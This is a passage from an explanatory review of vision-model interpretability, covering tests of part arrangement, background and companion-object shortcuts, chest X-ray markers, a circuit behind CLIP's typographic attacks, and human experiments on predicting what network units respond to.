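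But another of their results suggests the objective is only part of the explanation. They tested versions of ViT-B/16 that were all trained on labels but represented position in different ways. The standard version, which adds a learned vector for each position, scored 23.6 per cent. A version with rotary position embedding, which makes attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them, scored 51.4 per cent. So a network can become fairly sensitive to arrangement from labels alone.

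### Where distant patches matter

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block attention between patches at chosen distances. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

They altered one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, counting steps across and down. In the other, it could attend only to patches further away. The class token, from which the network computes its answer, could always attend to everything. After each change, they measured the CSS and how much the class token differed from its normal state.

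Limiting patches to their near neighbours disrupted both measures, most strongly in the middle layers. Limiting them to distant patches changed very little. The near-neighbour limit had a smaller effect in the label-trained ViT-B/16, whose CSS was low. Doshi and colleagues infer that early layers process small regions, middle layers reinterpret those regions using distant parts of the picture, and later layers gather the results.

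However, the two conditions remove very different amounts of information. Of the 256 patches, only 13 are within two steps of any given patch away from the edge, counting the patch itself. The near-only condition therefore blocks about 95 per cent of the patches and the distant-only condition about 5 per cent. A fairer control would let each patch attend to 13 distant patches. A similar mask did less harm in ViT-B/16, which is some reassurance, but this doesn't show whether the harm depends on how far away the blocked patches are or how many are blocked.

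The blocked "distant" connections also include fairly short ones. Two steps in DINOv2 span 28 pixels, and a piece of the anagram is 64 pixels wide, so many of the blocked connections lie within a single piece. The experiment shows that the network needs information from more than about 28 pixels away, but it doesn't show that the network compares one end of the animal with the other.

A second experiment blocked attention beyond two steps in every layer before a given point, or in every layer after it. In DINOv2 models of four sizes, the middle layers again had the greatest effect on the final class token. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) also report in *When Models See Wholes* that networks with a high CSS preserve the spatial layout of the patches into deeper layers, while the content of each patch changes to reflect its surroundings. A network would need both the layout and this content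 to compare parts explicitly.

### The pieces are not parts

The masking experiments locate an important step in the computation, which a test of labels alone can't do. But they don't identify a circuit that builds an animal from its parts. Nobody has shown which features the middle layers combine or which attention heads carry them. The 16 pieces are also arbitrary squares, so one might contain half an ear and some background.

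Moving a piece can also change which part it belongs to. A dark curve might belong to a wolf's back in one picture and an elephant's trunk in the other, so the same pieces can form different parts. A network could detect a trunk that runs across three pieces and a large ear somewhere else, then classify the picture as an elephant without checking where the ear is relative to the trunk. This network would be a bag-of-parts classifier with large parts, and it could still get a high CSS. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how networks combine parts.

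The anagrams could still help researchers find such a circuit. Methods like Vi-CD need a comparison image that isolates the property of interest, and an anagram pair comes close to isolating arrangement. Researchers would have to exchange activations between matching pieces rather than matching positions, because each position holds a different piece in the two pictures. This looks practical in a ViT-B/16, where an untrimmed piece covers exactly 4 by 4 patches. They could then look for the connections that carry information about a piece's new surroundings, and check whether features for ears or trunks appear along them.

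### Shapes in a fogged mirror

Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, scrambled an object's structure in another way, using pictures that imitate a shape wiped into a fogged mirror. They took 600 photographs from 100 categories and extracted each object's rim, dark regions and internal edges. These form a clearer opening in the fog that shows an unrelated scene. The opening lets through about 52 per cent of the scene, while the fog around it lets through 0.6 per cent. They varied the mirror, the scene and the version of the opening to make 14,400 pictures.

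The eight networks in the study correctly labelled 12 to 65 per cent of the structures when these appeared in black on grey, but 0.2 to 23 per cent of the finished pictures. When Vadaei and colleagues added the changes one by one, most of the loss came with heavy fog on plain grey, before any scene appeared, so competing scenes are not the main reason for the drop. DINOv2 fell from 54 to 15 per cent at that step and to 6.5 per cent in the finished pictures. Fog also reduces contrast, so the study can't separate the effect of lower contrast from that of the fog itself.

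The pattern across networks matches the anagram results. SigLIP2 did best on both the black shapes and the finished pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images recognised 21 per cent of the black shapes, compared with 32 per cent for a standard ResNet-50, so training for shape bias again brought no clear benefit.

To test arrangement, the researchers kept the mirror and scene the same and scrambled the opening by moving square tiles, horizontal bands or vertical bands. In all seven networks tested this way, the correct opening gave the object's category a higher score than any kind of scramble. For DINOv2, the correct opening raised the right category by an average of 223 places in the ranking of 1,000. But the right category seldom came first. Accuracy was at most 6.7 per cent with the correct opening and zero with the scrambles.

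DINOv2's internal activations contain more information than its answers show. Vadaei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations from other fogged pictures. It picked the right category out of 100 for 25 per cent of correct openings and about 1 per cent of scrambled ones. When they substituted an opening from another category, the classifier picked that category 53 per cent of the time. That figure is probably inflated because some substitutes came from photographs in the classifier's training set.

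The scrambles are a less precise test of arrangement than the anagrams. They preserve the area of the opening but match its other properties only approximately, and cutting an outline into tiles breaks its local curves. Only 38 per cent of the tile scrambles passed the researchers' quality checks, though those that did gave results in the same direction. The researchers tested only one level of fog, and they don't claim that the networks' responses depend only on geometry.

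People chose the right object from ten options in 70 per cent of 500 finished pictures. On nearly the same set, the chatbots GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52 and 79 per cent. Each picture received only 3 to 11 human answers, and the researchers couldn't confirm that every response form came from a different person. Neither the people nor the chatbots saw the scrambled openings, so these scores don't show how much either depends on arrangement.

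## Backgrounds, companion objects and written words as cues

Silhouettes and anagrams change the object, but a classifier can also get the right label from something outside the object, such as the grass under a cow, the feeder beside a hummingbird or a word printed across the picture.

### Why training favours such cues

Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss doesn't depend on which part of the image the network used. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that any correlation between images and labels can improve a network's performance if it also holds in the test images.

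Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels. Grass appears behind 90 of the cows and 10 of the camels, and sand behind the rest. A network that used only the background would classify 90 per cent of the photographs correctly.

A network could do better by using both the animal and its background. Suppose an animal is partly hidden, and the visible part makes a camel three times as likely as a cow. In the training set, grass makes a cow nine times as likely as a camel. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 3 in favour of a cow, so three out of four such training photographs show cows and "cow" is the best answer. But in a region where camels graze as often as cows, grass is not evidence for either animal, and the same rule mislabels a camel that the network would have labelled correctly without the background.

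The background helps most when the object is unclear. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the two labels are equally likely based on the animal alone, adding the background lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If the animal alone already makes one label 99 per cent likely, the background lowers the average loss only from 0.056 to 0.039.

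### Cutting objects out of photographs

Xiao and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each. They covered each object with copies of the background around it. Networks trained on ordinary photographs from the nine categories still labelled 41 to 46 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet labelled only 12 to 21 per cent correctly, a difference Xiao and colleagues could not explain.

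They also swapped the backgrounds behind the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 82.3 per cent of objects correctly when the background came from another image of the same category, and 76.3 per cent when it came from a random category. For a ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories, the figures were 89.9 and 75.6 per cent.

The same-category condition is essential because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy even when the background is suitable. The ImageNet-trained network scored 96.2 per cent on the untouched photographs and about 14 points less on the same-category composites. Researchers who compared only the original photographs with random backgrounds would have attributed a loss of 20 points to the background instead of 6.

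The worst cases are much worse than the average. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network classify the object as the background's category. They could try many backgrounds for each object, so this figure measures how easily someone could fool the network on purpose. A single insect background made a ResNet-50 classify about half of the other objects as insects.

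A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds labelled only 15 per cent of the background-only images correctly. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on objects with random backgrounds than a network trained on the original photographs, though somewhat less accurate on the original photographs. This is good evidence that networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds correlate with objects in their training images, since removing that correlation removed most of the reliance.

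### Scenes that fit less and less well

Backgrounds can range from slightly unusual to very unsuitable for an object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the degree of mismatch using 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs, checked the results by eye and pasted in objects from a library of 12,321 cut-outs.

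Bersch and colleagues ranked how well an object suited a scene by comparing its category with that of the original object. A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights for each category, and similar categories tend to have similar vectors. The vector for hen, for example, is close to those for other birds. They measured the distance between the two categories' vectors and averaged it over ten classifiers.

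In all 35 networks, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and background grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least similar pairings. The decline remained after controls for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it. But measuring distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings gave a differently shaped curve, so the result concerns scenes that are unrelated in the way classifiers group categories. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to them.

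When the object was removed, six representative networks still chose the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3 per cent of the scenes, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories nearest to the right one. Their accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. The networks therefore recognise most objects from the object itself, but the scene accounts for a substantial minority of their correct answers.

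When a model misidentifies an object in an unusual place, the background isn't always the cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined CLIP's errors on photos of animals in unfamiliar surroundings. CLIP did rely too much on backgrounds, but many of its errors came from an odd viewpoint, a change of scale or confusion between similar objects. Pasted images avoid this problem because the same cut-out can appear in every scene.

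Models that answer questions about images also differ in whether the surrounding scene helps them recognise an object. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 71 per cent of objects with the scene masked and 62 per cent with it visible, while the scene helped InternVL. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helped such models when the object was clear but hurt them when only its silhouette remained, as the loss calculation would suggest.

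### Objects that a network finds and then loses

When a network mislabels an object in an unsuitable scene, it may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object but given more weight to the scene. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in ViT-B/16, using 75,000 of their composite images. They applied the network's final scoring step to each patch separately to see which category it supported.

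In some of the mislabelled images, many patches supported the right category but the class token, which determines the answer, did not. In these "found-but-lost" cases, the patches and the class token moved together towards the object's category until the last layer. In that layer the patches kept moving towards it, but the class token's measured closeness to it fell from about 48 to 23 per cent. The right label was nearly always a close runner-up, and was among the top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases.

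Bersch and colleagues then wrote a rule that replaces the network's answer with its second choice when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second choice form a tighter cluster, and the two categories are not near neighbours. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost images and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, though they chose the rule's thresholds on the same images they used to measure this gain.

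Most of the decline with distance came from images in which few patches supported the object, so a scene more often prevents the model from detecting the object than overrules a detection. The patches can't show exactly where the evidence came from, because attention has mixed their information by the last layer. In easy images, even background patches support the object's category. Bersch and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the model's failures. Tracing the last layer's connections to the class token would be a natural way to look for it.

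### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

A companion object can be a stronger cue than a whole scene. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a companion feature harmful if it is enough to make a model assign a label when the labelled object is absent. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories for such features.

Their method splits a category's score into parts. It takes each unit's output in the second-to-last layer and multiplies it by that unit's weight for, say, "hummingbird". It then finds the main patterns in which the hummingbird training photographs differ from one another. The score is a sum of contributions from these patterns:

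f(x) = c + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Here c is the same for every image, and α₁(x) is the first pattern's contribution for image x. If one pattern captures the presence of a feeder, its contribution shows how much the feeder adds to "hummingbird".

For each category, a person inspected ten patterns. For each one, they looked at an image synthesised to maximise the pattern's contribution, the five training photographs where it contributed most, and heat maps of the important regions. They marked a pattern if it consistently showed something other than the labelled object. This took about 45 seconds per category. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful candidates remained in 233 categories.

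A bird feeder is clearly visible in only 15 per cent of the hummingbird photographs, far less than the 90 per cent in the example of cows and grass. But in the training set, these feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so labelling a photograph "hummingbird" whenever a feeder is detected is never wrong during training. A cue can therefore be rare within a category and still predict it almost perfectly.

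Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed the companion without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled empty feeders as hummingbirds. They gave the same label to feeders with clearly visible bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet category. The researchers used the patterns to find these photographs, so the examples show that a feeder can produce the label, but not how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would.

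Companion cues affect some newer models much less. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet categories, then compared how well models recognised the object with and without each cue. For the sulphur-crested cockatoo, the largest gap was 29.3 points in Llama 3.2 (with trees as the cue), 4 points in GPT-4o-mini and zero in Qwen2-VL. The small gaps mean little, because each is the largest of 32 and comes from sets of 50 images, where one image changes the result by 2 points.

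### Markers on chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what such networks relied on. Their 2020 preprint gives the details.

The first training collection followed the usual practice of the time by combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific articles and websites. Every difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second collection came from a single region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several.

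The networks did very well on new images from the collection they had trained on. Networks trained on the first collection lost half of their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other collection. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. This last result makes it unlikely that invisible infections caused the drop.

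X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million and would turn 1 to 10,000 into 100 to 1. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Out of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they don't give the average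 effect, but a marker shouldn't affect a diagnosis at all.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate system to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the markers and image borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The X-rays therefore contained a useful signal, and the classifiers probably used some of it.

Testing at a new hospital is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but it can miss some. The difference in patients' positions also occurred in the Spanish images, so the networks may have kept part of their performance there by relying on posture. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

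### People use the scene too

In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) showed 12 people photographs with an object pasted into an expected or an unexpected scene, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of scene fragments, and the participants typed the object's name. They named 77.4 per cent of the objects correctly in expected scenes and 56.0 per cent in unexpected ones.

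Some of this difference might come from colour, since a priest's robes can match the church wall. In a second experiment, Munneke and colleagues used greyscale pictures and paired objects of similar shape, such as a street lamp and a living-room lamp. Fourteen new participants were 63.0 per cent accurate in expected scenes and 49.7 per cent accurate in unexpected ones, so the meaning of the scene seems to matter.

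A drop of 13 or 21 points is about as large as the drops Bersch and colleagues found in networks, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested 40 people and a series of ResNets on the same 27 kinds of object. Both the people and the networks did worse with an unsuitable scene than with a suitable one. People did best with no scene, while the networks did at least as well with a suitable scene as with a white background.

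That could mean that networks get more help from scenery than people do. However, the networks saw large objects in the centre of the image, while people saw smaller ones in any of nine places for 32 milliseconds. Any busy scene would make the object harder for people to find. The unsuitable scenes reduced accuracy less in deeper networks, with the 152-layer ResNet losing less than the 6-layer one.

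People also seem to use the scene mainly when they need it. In *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, a suitable scene made people more accurate only for objects seen from unusual angles. Seijdel and colleagues report that backgrounds affect people less when nothing interrupts their view of the picture.

A network's use of context therefore doesn't show that it works differently from a person. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues that context is valuable as long as the classifier also models the object separately and then combines the two. Context becomes worrying when it overrides an object in plain view, as with the bees on the feeder. It is harder to say how often this happens to people. Munneke and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether a participant who missed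 the priest on the football field typed "player".

### A circuit for written words

CLIP can mistake a dog for an orange if someone writes "orange" on the photograph. These typographic attacks work because CLIP learned to pair pictures with captions, and words printed in a picture probably often matched its caption.

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find the connections responsible for an OpenCLIP model's response to written words. For an ordinary category, Vi-CD compares a photograph with a copy that has the object removed. For written words, they kept the object in both images and added a word to one, so the circuit could include only connections whose signal changed when the word was added.

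They then weakened the effect of the writing. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the word, which gives a direction v for each patch. When the model processes a new image, the method removes part of the activation h that points along v:

h_new = h − a · max(c, 0) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The strength is set by a. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then c = 3, so full strength (a = 1) leaves (0, 4) and half strength (a = 0.5) leaves (1.5, 4). The rest of the activation is unchanged, so the component can still pass on information about the object.

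The table gives average results for 13 words that had proved effective in attacks. An attack succeeds when the model's top prediction is the written word.

| Added text | Attack success (per cent) | Accuracy on attacked images (per cent) | Accuracy on images without text (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
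| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The large fall in attack success partly reflects a choice by Żukowska and colleagues, who set the strength to cut it by 90 per cent. The other columns are more informative. For large words, accuracy on attacked images rose by about 15 points, recovering roughly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the added text. Attack success fell by 36 points, more than twice as much, so many of the blocked attacks probably still ended in a wrong label. The model mislabels 43 per cent of images even without added text. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.2 points. Border text was harder to suppress, and the same reduction in attack success lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 points.

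Weakening the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have this effect, so general disruption to the model doesn't explain the result. Changing only the early layers stopped many attacks, which suggests that the model processes the written word along a separate route, starting at an early stage.

A shortcut can have a compact circuit whose purpose people understand. The circuit for written words is clearer than Vi-CD's circuits for animals, whose edges may carry outline, texture or parts. The edges of the written-word circuit can be interpreted because the paired images differ only in their writing. Neither a circuit's small size nor its control over the label is evidence that it builds an object from parts.

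Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for known attack words, so an attacker might evade the defence by choosing another word. Testing the "orange" circuit against "espresso" would show whether the model has one route for reading or many. Researchers could also apply the method to chest X-rays, where adding or removing a marker is as easy as adding a word. Pairs of bird photos that differ only in a feeder would be harder to make, because the feeder may hide part of the bird.

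## Experiments in which people predict what a unit responds to

Neuhaus and colleagues labelled a pattern "bird feeder" after looking at a few images, and Olah and colleagues named the wheel and window units in InceptionV1 in much the same way. If such a name is right, it should help people predict how the unit responds to images they have not seen. Several groups have tested this with human participants.

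### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the basic experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant clicks the one they think activates the unit more. This is a forced-choice experiment, so someone who guesses will be right half the time.

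The units were channels of InceptionV1, the network with the car and dog-head circuits. Each channel's response was averaged over all positions in the image. In one condition the reference images were photographs, and in another they were feature visualizations, the synthesised images that Olah and colleagues used to name units.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references and 82 per cent with feature visualizations. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with visualizations. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy fell to 73 per cent with a photograph and 64 per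 cent with a visualization.

Borowski and colleagues argue that photographs are the right test images because people want to know how a network responds to ordinary pictures, though this choice might seem to give the example photographs an unfair advantage. They had included the example photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants. Units that researchers had chosen as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The easiest units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. But Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how they did it.

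### Covering part of a photograph

A dog's eye nearly always appears with the rest of its face, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. Supporters of feature visualization argue that a synthesised image contains only what causes the response. If so, the image should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how well people predict what a unit responds to, with 323 online participants and over 12,000 trials. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy, and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants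 saw nine strongly activating reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more.

| Reference images | Correct choices (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67 |
| Photographs, visualizations with photographs, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67 |
| None | 60 |

People were right 60 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the unit, so the baseline here should be 60 per cent rather than 50. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the proportion of correct predictions with it minus the proportion without it. By this measure, the visualizations improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. In the original experiment, they improved it by about 32 points, and photographs by about 42.

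Simple rules did nearly as well as the participants. Choosing the copy that left the main object most visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

The experiment shows that someone can recognise the kind of photograph a unit responds to without being able to say which part of it matters. The units may still respond to a definite cue, despite the poor results. A square 90 pixels wide covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so it may hide the eye together with most of the face. Accuracy also varied a lot between units, and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the response.

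### Nine networks and harder pairs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the original task to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a network with more units has less need to store several features in each one, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's.

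The study covered 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), several ResNets and two vision transformers. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks meant to exclude careless participants.

People shown photographs as references were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets gave higher scores, and the newest designs did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Networks whose decisions were more like people's did not have more predictable units. Colin and colleagues likewise found that a closer match with human perception did not make features easier to understand.

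A score of 80 per cent applies only to extreme images. For each unit, the reference images came from the 180 ImageNet training images that activated it most, and the strongly activating test images were the next 20. So every strongly activating image was among the top 200 of roughly 1.3 million.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captions. They kept the reference images but used less extreme test images, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile. Only one photograph in a hundred activates a unit more strongly than that, yet accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell nearly to chance when the references were feature visualizations. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one.

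This test would be unfair if a unit responded most strongly to one thing and more weakly to something unrelated. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the responses of 15 GoogLeNet units formed a single smooth distribution with no separate bump at the high end. But responses to unrelated things can also combine into a smooth distribution, and Cammarata had seen no curve in many of the images that weakly activated a curve detector.

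Moderate responses matter for circuits because later units receive them too. The car unit in InceptionV1 adds up its inputs, so a "wheel" unit that responds moderately to something else will still affect it. If people can predict the wheel unit only when it responds most strongly, the label "wheel" describes a small part of what the car unit receives from it.

### How uncertain one unit's score is

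Each unit's score in the 2023 study comes from 30 answers. If people's true accuracy for a unit is p, a score based on n answers has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If participants get 24 of the 30 answers right, their score is 80 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 0.073. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 66 to 94 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers per unit because they accepted a standard error of up to 0.1 for each unit's score.

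If people answer 20 of 30 questions correctly for one unit and 24 of 30 for another, that is only weak evidence that the first unit is harder to predict. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. People can also score well by guessing. The chance of guessing at least 20 of 30 answers right is about 5 per cent, so if nobody understood any of 84 units, people would still score 67 per cent or more on about four of them. Anyone who tests many units and reports only those with the best scores will include some whose scores came from lucky guesses.

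The real uncertainty is probably even larger, because the 30 answers come from three people judging each of ten pairs of test images. If a pair is misleading, all three may get it wrong. In the extreme case where the three always agree, there are only ten independent answers, and the standard error of the score rises to 0.13.

Averages over many units are much more reliable than scores for single units. In a pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15, so an average over 84 units has a standard error of about 0.016. The experiment can therefore support the conclusion that scale brings no large improvement, but 30 answers would give little information about a particular car unit.

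### Fur, a paw or a whole dog

Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, and those that activate it least all show buildings. One participant decides that the unit responds to fur, another to paws, and a third to whole dogs. Shown new photographs of a dog and a bridge, all three predict that the dog will activate the unit more. The unit gets a perfect score, but if it responds to fur, two of the three participants were wrong about what it responds to.

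Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge the problem with the example of a unit for feathers, where the photographs that activate it most strongly would also show beaks, claws and blue sky. The curve detector has the same problem, because participants could have predicted many of its strongest responses by looking for clocks.

People may not need a theory about what the unit responds to. Participants in the 2023 experiment had to choose which set of reference images better matched a test image, and the instructions did not mention units or features. They could have answered by overall resemblance, without deciding what the images have in common.

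A high score shows that the unit's strongest images share something that people can see and that its weakest images lack. A unit whose strongest images had nothing visible in common would score close to 50 per cent. The score can't show whether a unit detects a car by the arrangement of its parts or detects shiny paint.

### Test images that separate the explanations

The same design could test a part-whole claim if researchers chose two test images for which the explanations lead to different predictions. Suitable pairs can be taken from the table of predictions for altered photographs of cars, which shows which image in each pair should activate the unit more under each explanation. One pair could be a car with its parts rearranged and a car with its texture replaced, each in its original scene. Another could be a car on a plain background and a scene with the car erased.

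| What the unit relies on | Parts rearranged or texture replaced? | Plain background or car erased? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole: parts in the right places | Texture replaced | Plain background |
| Bag of parts: parts in any places | About equal | Plain background |
| Texture: the car's surface pattern | Parts rearranged | Plain background |
| Context: the surroundings | About equal | Car erased |

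Each row has a different combination of answers, so the two pairs together distinguish all four explanations, provided that the replacement texture leaves the parts recognisable. Researchers can find out which row fits a unit by recording its responses. They need participants only to test whether an explanation of the unit lets people predict those responses.

For example, one group could see only the usual reference photographs, and a second group could also see the circuit diagram with windows above wheels. If the diagram helps, the second group should make better predictions about rearranged cars, and the difference between the groups would measure how much the circuit adds to the photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues note that their occlusion design is easy to adapt, and making these pairs would only require rearranging parts of the image instead of covering them.

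The experiment would need a third button for "about equal", which lowers the success rate from guessing to one in three, and a group that gets no explanation, as in the occlusion study. People rely on shape themselves, so many would probably expect the car with its parts in place to activate the unit more, whatever the unit actually responds to. Including units from several rows of the table would stop this habit from producing a high score.

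People's predictions also depend on the reference images. They can't tell from ordinary photographs of cars how the unit responds to wheels above windows, but they could if the weakly activating images included a rearranged car. In Borowski and colleagues' study, accuracy tended to improve when participants saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and three participants said the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions.

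### When a visualization misleads

Feature visualizations are less helpful than photographs, and they also have another problem. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a synthesised image activates the same intermediate units in InceptionV1 as the photographs it is supposed to explain.

They used the units in the last layer, each of which computes the score for one category, so its intended meaning is known. For a "cat" unit, they synthesised an image and compared the activity it caused in each earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of cats. They put the resulting similarity on a scale:

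(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between the synthesised image and photographs of its category, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of that category, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different categories. A value of 1 means a synthesised cat is processed like a real cat, and 0 means it resembles a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If s_vis is 0.32, s_same is 0.5 and s_diff is 0.3, the result is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1.

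The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The synthesised images therefore reached a high score for the category largely by activating the network differently from photographs. Some difference is expected, because photographs of one category also share backgrounds that a synthesised image may leave out. But an image that really showed how the network recognises cats should at least activate the middle layers' detectors for parts of cats.

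This weakens the case for reading a circuit from visualizations, but only indirectly, because Geirhos and colleagues tested images made for whole categories, not for units in the middle of the network, such as those for wheels and windows. The wheel unit's visualization might pass the same check, since fewer layers separate that unit from the pixels, but someone would have to test it to find out.

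They also proved a more general limit. A visualization shows the image that gives a unit its highest response, sometimes along with the one that gives the lowest. Two car units could share both images, with responses of 1 and 0, but one could respond at 0.9 to a car with its wheels on top and the other at 0.1. Their visualizations would be identical, so nobody could use them to tell which unit depends on the arrangement of parts. Guessing 0.5 for that car would be wrong by 0.4 for both units.

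Geirhos and colleagues showed that no rule can reliably predict any unit's responses from just the two images that produce its highest and lowest responses. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong on at least one image by at least half the distance between the highest and lowest responses. Always guessing the halfway value would do no worse in the worst case. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler kinds of function. Accurate predictions can be guaranteed only when someone already knows a great deal about the function, for instance that it is a straight line with a single number as its input.

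The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. People who saw visualizations answered 82 per cent of Borowski and colleagues' easiest questions correctly. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm an explanation. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but it still labels photographs almost as before.

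The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most. They are better guides to how it responds to other extreme photographs, but they don't determine how it responds to everything else, as the sharp drop in people's accuracy on harder pairs shows.

### Scores that need no participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic methods to replace these experiments.

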